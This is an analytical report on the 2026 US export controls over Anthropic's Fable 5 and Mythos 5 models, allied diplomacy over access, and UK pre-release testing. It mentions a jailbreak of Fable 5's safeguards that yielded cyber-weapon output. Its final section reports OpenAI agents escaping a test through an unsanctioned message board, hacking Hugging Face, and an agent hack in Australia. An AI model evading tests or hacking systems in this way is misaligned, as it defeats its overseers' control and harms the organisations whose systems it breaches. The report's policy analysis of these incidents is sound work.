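The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a prompt. The deemed-export rule applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. A person using Fable 5 over the internet sees only its answers, never its weights or code. Commerce took the view in 2009 that using cloud computing remotely is not an export, and it kept to that view in opinions in 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

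The department could reply that access does pass on some of the technology, because a user who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them. Harvard Law Review doubts that this would persuade a court. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

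Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers another argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool might therefore itself be an export. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, though, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

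The law therefore applied more clearly to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handled the weights than to a British or Japanese agency that only sent questions to an American server. But a company that faces criminal penalties for ignoring an order has to comply even if the order is legally doubtful, and a court challenge takes time. Legion, a legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

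Four members of the House asked Lutnick whether his department had consulted and given public notice, as the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had conducted no review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter.

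### Why Anthropic did not block only foreigners

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a French student in Boston, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough.

Checking nationality was even harder for business customers, because many of their requests come from software. If an insurance company in Ohio builds Fable 5 into its claims system, Anthropic can see the company's account but not whether the employee using the system is Canadian. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that some customers' systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company might be using Fable 5 without having chosen it.

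Anthropic had about an hour and a half's notice, and each mistake could have been an offence, so shutting down everything was probably the only safe course. With a few weeks' notice, it could perhaps have asked business customers to certify who used the model. Lutnick's second letter made compliance much easier because he approved whole organisations together with their foreign staff, so nobody had to check the nationality of each employee at an approved bank.

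### The weakness in the safeguards

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how they might do so or say what evidence he had.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that a user could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain something that worked as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Anthropic refused and that the administration turned to export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

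Anthropic disputed this, saying that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor and already known. When the company tried Amazon's tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the single piece of exploit code. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* said that Amazon's staff had asked the questions "normal defenders would ask AI".

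Anthropic had billions of dollars of sales at stake, but others can easily repeat these tests, and they make the Amazon finding look like a poor reason for a worldwide ban. The government's better argument is that Fable 5, unlike Haiku 4.5, had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, so a small gap in those safeguards might lead to a large one. The British result was more worrying than Amazon's in this respect because the testers had got the model to take several steps of an attack. It is unclear whether Commerce knew of that result or relied on it.

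Kessler said that the department had acted on an evaluation of the risks and that such assessments were the US centre's job. He would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. According to Anthropic, the US centre's researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought so of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the model had to be withdrawn within hours.

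Anthropic's fix was fairly modest. The company trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. The government could argue that the fix proves there was a flaw and that Anthropic acted only under pressure. A critic could reply that a deadline would have achieved the same result. Who is right depends largely on what the government and Anthropic said to each other before 12 June, and their accounts conflict.

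Some observers suspected that hostility to Anthropic was also a motive for the export controls. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. But the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Hostility may still explain why the government gave Anthropic an order but made only a request of OpenAI.

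### Why allies were shut out

Banning foreign access was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the same technique and the order would have let Anthropic keep serving him inside the United States. The order also excluded the British testers who had been looking for such weaknesses. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence at that time.

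IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers the most plausible defence of Washington's intentions. Export control was probably the only legal tool officials could use immediately, and it works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans. If so, excluding Europeans was a side effect. The models were also equally unavailable in the United States, France and Japan.

This explains the first two weeks well, but not what came next. Britain asked for an exemption over the first weekend, and Washington replied that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. By 26 June, the administration had had time to choose who should get Mythos 5 back, and it approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. An Australian working for an approved American bank could use the model again, but one working for Australia's own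 cyber agency could not. Officials may simply have begun with the organisations they knew best, without meaning to exclude the agency, but the effect on it was the same.

### What was interrupted

The best-documented losses are commercial. Customers everywhere lost a model that had been on sale for three days, and Legion said in its court filing that its developers in Canada could no longer use it. Anthropic's foreign employees, including any in allied countries such as Canada and Britain, lost access for two weeks. The company may have needed some of them for the repair.

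Governments also lost access, though fewer details are available. The European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, began assessing the consequences, the Irish Times reported. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* cites reports that the cut-off affected all four of America's Five Eyes partners and the UK institute. Anthropic's account of the repair mentions tests by the US centre but none by the UK institute, so the institute may have had to wait until the model returned to check whether its own jailbreak still worked.

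According to SiliconANGLE, the British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost a model they were using for vital research. He may have been right about the number, but few research projects can have come to depend on Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because both models were only three days old.

The cutoff affected the American government less. Officials and company executives told the Irish Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models, although parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

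Defenders still had other models. Anthropic said that the order affected only Mythos 5, so in principle the organisations it had admitted to Mythos Preview could have kept using that model. GPT-5.5 also remained on sale. An agency that had planned for the switch could therefore have continued most of its work with these somewhat weaker models, but one that had just rebuilt its procedures around Mythos 5 would have faced more disruption.

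### What people feared

More than 170 technology executives predicted other harms, warning in an open letter that the ban deprived defenders of their best tools while China's capabilities advanced, DW reported. Such damage is hard to measure even afterwards, because a ministry cannot count the flaws it would have found with the model.

Investors worried about sales. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank said the move was "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it proved more than temporary. American developers were spending on the assumption that customers worldwide would buy their best models, and the cutoff gave foreign customers a reason to keep an alternative ready.

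Allied politicians worried mostly about another cutoff. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, did not blame anyone for the ban but said that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" and fail to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reported that politicians in Britain, France and the Netherlands also called for more control over what some now described as critical infrastructure. The 18-day interruption did limited damage, but one that came during a large cyberattack, or after a country had spent two years building its defences around one model, could do far more.

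### The power that Commerce kept

Lutnick withdrew the controls, but in his letter of 30 June he reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Customers got no protection, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

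Anthropic went further in its own announcement. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised the US government earlier access to the models and their safeguards, staff to help during testing, and computing power for research. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. The company hoped this could become the beginnings of a template for global coordination, but it made the promises only to Washington. If the company and the US government clash over these promises, a British or Japanese agency could lose access to its model over a dispute it has no part in.

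Buying from another American company would not remove this risk. Kessler told the House committee that developers who did not follow the executive order's voluntary route now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

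## June to August 2026: allies bargain to be counted as trusted partners

The leaders of the Group of Seven (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) met in Evian, France, on 15 June, three days after the Commerce Department's order. The European Union also takes part in G7 meetings. Every leader there except Donald Trump represented people whom the order barred from using Anthropic's two newest models.

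### The scheme discussed at Evian

Around the opening dinner, several delegations raised the problem with Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreign nationals, as Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*. A diplomat told the reporters that the partners could be countries or companies.

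It was unclear whether countries or only companies could be trusted partners. If Germany became one, its government could presumably decide which agencies and hospitals used a model. But if Washington admitted only companies, a bank in Frankfurt might get the model while Germany's cyber agency did not. Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used the term "trusted partner", so the Europeans were in effect asking to join an American list with no published rules.

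Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, appealed to American self-interest, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that the European and American financial systems are interconnected. The French government also thought it dangerous to deny allies the models when they needed stronger tools to protect energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*.

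Diplomats also argued that sharing with trusted partners would help keep China from catching up, according to The National (2026). This argument was weaker because Lutnick had justified the order by the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models, and each extra partner gives them another possible way in. The governments needed rules on who could log in and how partners would report misuse to meet his concern, but they published none in June.

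On 17 June about a dozen AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that they included the head of a leading AI company from every G7 country, and takes this as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. The leaders largely avoided discussing the cut-off. "No, it wasn't addressed head-on," Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral AI, told Politico (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). The participants talked instead about supply chains, China and common standards for developers.

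Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI, and Canada agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted an international forum on how to evaluate and test models. Mensch was wary, saying that a company that owns the standards can become impossible to dislodge from foreign markets, though he competes with the American companies and so has an interest in making this argument. Allies had their own reason for caution, since a government could adopt American standards in full and still have no claim to an American model.

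Washington did not publicly reject the trusted-partner scheme, but it granted no exemption, even to Britain. A White House official said only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and would address the security concerns about Anthropic's model, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

### What the leaders wrote, and what followed

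The G7 leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, on subjects from drug trafficking to cancer, according to *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (Macron, 2026). None was devoted to frontier AI, which got one paragraph in the *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (G7, 2026). The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to keep discussing the opportunities and risks of AI. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group, made up of specialists from financial authorities, to share more information, and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. They did not mention access or trusted partners. They called on all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" only in a passage about energy and other commodities.

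Macron promised more in person than the leaders had in writing. He said he expected progress on access in the coming weeks, and that several democracies would build a "platform" to set common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats. He said ministers would finalise this work in September.

Two weeks later Lutnick lifted the controls, which restored everyone's access to Fable 5 but did not create a scheme for allies. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about an international organisation for AI safety, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. Their French chair concluded that members needed to coordinate how they share information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them.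 The ministers considered a high-level group to connect the G7's separate channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to create one, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

Over four months, diplomacy had therefore shifted from using models to exchanging information about them. The exchange could be valuable, particularly if one country's testers discovered a dangerous capability and quickly warned the others. But it would not let a cyber agency use the models to search its own government's software for vulnerabilities.

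### NATO leaders in Ankara

When NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, the controls were no longer in force, but allied organisations were still waiting for Mythos 5. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), European members wanted access to Mythos for cyber defence and were also building their own military AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries, provided they moved first. To do so with a restricted American model, however, Estonia would need permission from both Washington and Anthropic.

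The NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber agency that had lacked access in April, were already testing the model for cyber defence and spying. In one government test, it found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. Allies could infer that their own secret networks probably contain similar flaws. American officials could equally take the result as a reason to restrict access to the model.

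The allies did not expect the Ankara summit to settle who should decide which of them got such models. Two days before it began, Stanciuc expected the official proceedings to barely mention the subject and the argument to be confined to informal conversations. NATO adopts its joint texts by consensus, so the other members could not have included a complaint about American policy without American consent. They also had more pressing requests for Trump, including support for Ukraine.

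NATO itself was reportedly among the organisations Anthropic had admitted on 2 June. That access might help protect the alliance's shared networks, but it would not let Estonia's cyber agency examine Estonian hospitals' systems.

### What the EU, Canada, Japan and Australia sought

The European Commission negotiated separately with Anthropic and the US government. On 1 July its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said he looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. He also confirmed that the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. A European delegation was in the United States to arrange a technology dialogue on frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. It was still working out what the dialogue would cover, how often the two sides would meet and how senior the officials would be.

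Regnier also said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". That legislation included the AI Act, which was the Commission's best means of pressing the companies. But relying on it made the talks with Washington harder, because the administration disliked the EU's rules. Trump blamed the gap on the Europeans and said that they were "losing their way entrepreneurially".

In June 2026, Canada sought both access to American AI and independence from it. Early in the month, its government announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Prime Minister Mark Carney said in Dublin, on his way to the summit in Evian, that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). At the summit, Canada backed the American-led coalition. A country that cannot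 be sure of either access or independence has good reason to pursue both, although the two efforts compete for the same money and staff.

Japan's finance minister had obtained Mythos Preview through the US Treasury before the cut-off. In the G7, Japan concentrated on rules. At the October meeting, its communications minister offered cooperation on assessing risks and sharing information, and promoted the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary commitments for developers that Japan launched in 2023. 春夏冬 reports that 31 organisations had described their compliance by October 2026, up from 19 in the first round. The process helps Japan set international expectations of developers, but it does not oblige any of them to supply a model.

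Australia, which is not a G7 member and was not at Evian, made its public effort through the Five Eyes. In August it hosted the group's interior and security ministers, who promised to work with industry on "timely access".

Some governments wanted a say in the rules as well as access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process so they could apply similar standards, instead of having controls imposed on them.

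### Why Europeans joined Pax Silica anyway

Pax Silica is an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and the critical minerals they depend on. Frontier models depend on companies that mine and refine minerals, build chip-making machines and manufacture chips, and on data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Many of these steps take place outside the United States, so Washington needs foreign partners even if it keeps the finished models to itself.

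The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica in late June, according to Axios, while the ban on foreign access was still in force. The arrangement helps secure supplies for models they were not allowed to use, but it also addresses a separate weakness, Europe's dependence on China for minerals, which would have existed whatever Lutnick did. Already without access to the models, Europe would also have been short of minerals if it had refused to join. The G7 leaders and their partners had just backed 195 projects at Evian, worth €64 billion in joint investment, to diversify their supplies.

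A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, use American technology where possible and find their own alternatives where it was not. Cohere hopes to sell them those alternatives, so he is not neutral, but his description fits Canada and the EU well.

Membership did not give the Europeans access to Mythos 5, at least not immediately. But some of them control a part of the chip supply chain that the United States would struggle to replace, notably the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits. Analysts have proposed trading such assets for access.

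### The White House takes over the guest lists

Until June, a developer that restricted a model normally chose who could use it, though Anthropic had already been obliged to discuss its Mythos list with officials. Within about six weeks, the government had a decisive say in who got access.

| Date in 2026 | Model or programme | Who chose the users |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
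| 2 June | Expansion of Project Glasswing | Anthropic, after discussions with the government |
| 26 June | Mythos 5, partly restored | The Commerce Department, through a list attached to its letter |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with a small group of vetted partners at the government's request |
| Mid-July | New partners for Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak | Reportedly subject to government approval |

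GPT-5.6 is the more informative of the two June cases because the government never issued a formal order. Axios described OpenAI as "forced" into a staggered release. OpenAI could in principle have declined the government's request, but it had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations received new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CNBC's account, as relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies had previously chosen the members of their defensive programmes, Glasswing and Daybreak, but now needed approval for them under a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

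Both accounts could be accurate. A company may have no legal duty to submit its list and still expect trouble if it doesn't, particularly after Kessler's warning to developers in July. Money probably mattered less than this threat. The Pentagon has awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts of up to $200 million each, but $200 million is about 1% of Anthropic's estimated annual revenue at the start of 2026.

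American companies soon wanted places on the list too. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggests that membership of the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies the most advanced models before their public release, may be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Its headline indicates that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government still would not release details of the underlying framework.

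The administration has a fair reason not to publish exactly which cyber tests make a model "covered". A developer could train a model to avoid the designation, and an enemy could learn what American officials fear most. But this does not explain why the administration could not publish the conditions for becoming a partner. A Canadian agency could meet a requirement to vet its staff or log every request if it knew of the requirement. If the agency is turned down now, it may not even be able to find out whether the company or the government made the decision.

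*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, although Trump's executive order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The disclaimer matters to allies because under an ordinary licensing law, an applicant can usually read the criteria, receive a decision and challenge it. If officials get the same result through requests and private letters, a company has little to appeal against, and a foreign government that wanted to be its customer has even less.

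### Will the United States export different grades of model?

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) forecasts that the United States could keep selling AI abroad but offer different countries different versions of the same systems. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would bargain for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees against a cut-off, while other countries would get more limited versions under closer monitoring. This arrangement would rank countries by how much of a model's ability they could use, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 ranked them for exports of chips and weights.

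A developer that runs a model on its own machines could, technically, easily give countries different levels of access. It could keep one set of weights and attach different settings to each customer's account. One setting might allow a Japanese cyber agency to request working exploits, while another blocked such requests from a country that Washington trusted less. The developer could change either setting overnight. But American control would weaken wherever open-weight or foreign models were good enough to use instead.

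Chicago Policy Review gives a plausible reason for Washington to want graded access. If it releases its best models everywhere, China can copy or distil them, but if it sells nothing, American companies lose the revenue and influence that come from the world's dependence on their products. Grades would let it sell widely while holding back the most dangerous abilities. The journal compares this with arms exports, in which the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment for itself, but it considers a fighter aircraft largely fixed once delivered, unlike a hosted model. The F-35 is a somewhat closer precedent than this suggests, because it needs regular American software and data.

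From 1 July, there were something like two grades of access. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. A bank on Lutnick's list could therefore test its systems with abilities unavailable to a bank in Toronto.

The rest of the forecast fits the summer's events less well. Lutnick's June order distinguished only between Americans and everyone else, so it treated Australians the same as Russians. Many of the differences in allies' access came from the companies' decisions. The European Commission had GPT-5.5-Cyber because OpenAI had offered it, but was still negotiating with Anthropic. There is also no public evidence that a developer gave one ally a weaker version of a model than it gave another under the same name. This is only modest reassurance, because customers cannot see the settings on a hosted model.

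So far, countries' access has looked more likely to differ in timing than in which version of a model they receive. The first partners for GPT-5.6 got it before other customers, whose disadvantage was the delay. Countries that receive the same model later can plan for the weeks in between, but if they never received it, their defenders might fall further behind attackers with each release. Governments should therefore watch whether allied agencies ever receive the fuller versions of restricted models, which would be better evidence for or against the forecast than another delayed launch.

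### Would allies look elsewhere?

Chicago Policy Review itself raises the objection that if Washington restricts its models too much or too unpredictably, allies may build their own or turn to China, and Washington would lose the influence it was trying to protect. It doubts that Europe would gain by turning to China, because Europe would exchange one dependence for another that is probably deeper and more harmful to its industry. Europe also lacks the integrated capital market, cheap energy and giant cloud companies needed to pay for successive generations of frontier models.

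Events since June only partly support the objection. Carney called for diversification, the Commission had already proposed laws to reduce reliance on American technology, and Bitter found G7 members pursuing independence and cooperation at once. But the same governments kept asking for American models, and the Europeans signed Pax Silica during the ban. At Evian, leaders and executives agreed most readily on keeping China out. Allies were protecting themselves against another cut-off, which is much easier than giving up American technology.

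This may be a poor guide to what allies do over ten years. A ministry can sign a declaration in a week, but it takes years to open data centres, train staff and move government systems to another supplier. By the time Washington saw allied customers leave, those customers might have made investments elsewhere that they would not abandon just because the rules had improved. Some may also keep using American models for work that any good model can do while moving their most sensitive systems to other suppliers, so total sales could hold up even as American influence over allied security declined.

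To avoid this, Chicago Policy Review recommends that Washington agree on a framework with its allies before a ranking develops by accident. Allies would learn what determines the models they receive, when the government may restrict them and what protection they have against a sudden withdrawal. In return, they would accept common security standards, report incidents, control who used the models and limit onward sharing. These commitments would address much of Lutnick's stated worry about diversion to hostile intelligence services. But Washington would lose some freedom of action, since it could no longer remove an ally's access in an evening without breaking its word.

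## September to December 2026: British testers lose and regain early access

The UK AI Security Institute has no power to demand a model, but the leading developers had long let it test their models before release. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the British testers.

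### A restricted model without a British test

Anthropic built Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It offered the model through two schemes that vet applicants, one for defensive security professionals and one, developed with the US government, for biologists. The company said that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model for now, and that it was working with the government to admit more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

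In April, Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview mostly for American companies, but the UK institute still tested the model before the announcement. In September, the company applied the restriction to testers as well as users, so the institute had to wait alongside foreign banks and power companies.

Nobody in Britain could buy access to Mythos 5.1, so testers who had missed the early version could not buy the finished one instead, as they can when a developer releases a model to the public. This also affected several allies that rely on what the institute publishes. The Australian Signals Directorate had based part of its April advice on the British tests of Mythos Preview, and it would have no such tests of Mythos 5.1 to use.

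Jones reports that the institute was still able to test OpenAI's new model, Astra, in the same week. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and placed it in its "critical" category for cyber capability. The danger of Mythos 5.1 therefore cannot fully explain why Anthropic withheld it. Anthropic's relationship with the US government may explain the decision better. After the June controls, the company had promised US officials earlier access to its most capable models and close cooperation on releases.

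The British government did not complain in public. The Cabinet Office said that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Personal connections had not secured early access to the model either, although Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who chairs a public research funding agency, had just taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. A parliamentary committee chair noted his new role with concern in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

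### The White House asks the companies to wait

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not had access to Anthropic's model.

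Two days before the report, President Trump met Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered these models. They were already on sale, so the institute could presumably test them as a customer. But it would have missed the weeks before release, when a developer can still act on testers' findings, and it would have had only the customer version, with all safeguards switched on.

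A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure American systems before developers shared the models with partners, a reason that Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reported. The official's other reason was that "they're American companies", and the official added that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

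The practical reason makes some sense for defensive access. If a model can find flaws in the software that American agencies use, those agencies benefit from looking first. But the UK institute mostly runs models on practice networks it builds itself, so its tests would not expose American systems unless the model leaked or a tester misused it. Each additional holder makes a leak more likely, but the developers may be more vulnerable than the institute. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian in October that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

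Even a short American review could leave British testers no time with a model before its release. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 October and plans to release it on 31 October. If both governments start testing at once, each has 30 days. If the American review comes first and takes the full 30 days that Trump's June executive order allows, the British testers receive the model on release day. In 2024, the two countries' institutes had worked in parallel and helped each other interpret the results.

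Politics may also have played a part. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. The UK institute is a national body, but it has done more than any other to build an international network of testers.

### Was this the policy with every new model?

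The official's claim that this had always been the policy is hard to square with the record of British tests.

| Model | Release | What the UK institute received |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Tested before release; results shared with the US institute |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | Tested before release, jointly with the US institute |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Tested before release, jointly with the US institute |
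| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Tested before the announcement |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Safeguards tested before release, as the US government also did |
| OpenAI Astra | 3 September 2026 | Tested in the week of release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September 2026 | Not provided |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly held back at the White House's request |

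In the clearest counterexample, listed in the first row, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British testers before it had any agreement with the American institute, which received the British results second-hand. That was under Biden, but the UK institute also tested Mythos Preview and Fable 5 early under Trump, so there are counterexamples even if the official meant only Trump's policy.

More plausibly, administration officials came to think of "America first, then partners" as their policy only over that summer. Trump's June executive order had put American officials ahead of other partners, and Constantin reported that by July the administration was approving the companies' lists of users. On this account, the September request was the first time, at least in public, that officials applied the policy to a foreign testing body. The testing of Astra would fit this account if American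 testers finished before the British began, but whether they did is unknown.

### The reversal of 11 October

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

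Seventeen days passed between the two newspaper reports, and commentators often give this as the length of the interruption. The figure appears in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test at least five weeks before the Telegraph's story, so the gap for that model was at least twice as long. The end date is also uncertain, because the reports do not give the day a developer next handed over a model.

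It is also unclear whether the White House's request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. Kommersant and Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, both say Anthropic restricted access after the request, which they date to September. The model came out around three weeks before Politico's report. Officials may have made the request much earlier than anyone disclosed, or Anthropic may have agreed a list of American users with them and left the institute off it before any general request.

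Lobbying is the only reported cause of the reversal. Butcher relays a Telegraph report that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately pressed the administration. This is plausible and would fit how Japan got Mythos Preview in the spring, through talks between ministers. But the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, and a British minister obviously benefits from this account. American agencies may simply have finished testing the September models, in which case Washington gave up little by restoring access.

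Britain also had something to offer in Inspect, a free program that the UK institute wrote. Several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use it to run their tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who think the institute should rely less on early access, see Inspect as a possible industry standard. There is no evidence that it influenced the White House. Because it is open source, Britain could not easily take it away, but the expertise of the people who maintain it is harder to replace.

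The reversal allowed developers to share their models but did not require them to. Neither the Reuters report nor Butcher's names a model the institute received as a result, or explains whether American testers still get access first. Both mention only Britain. An institute in Japan, Canada or Australia would have to ask separately for the same treatment, and would have fewer testers and less to offer in return.

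### Who hears when a model misbehaves

Testing before release cannot catch every problem, so governments also need to learn quickly about those that arise after release or inside a developer's own laboratory. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got out of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets online. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked Narayan which rules required developers to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

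Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) briefed Parliament on the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute had reported over the summer. In every case, the operators had given an agent a task and left it to work for hours or days with little or no supervision. The government knew about the institute's incidents directly, but for the others it depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

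An ally can itself be the victim of a hack by an AI agent. In September CNN reported one in Australia by an OpenAI agent, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite as an example of agents "hacking governments". It is less clear when the Australian government learned of it, and from whom. A government in that position needs the developer's help, because its own technicians can see which files the agent opened but not what task it had been given or which other systems it had tried, both of which the developer should have on record.

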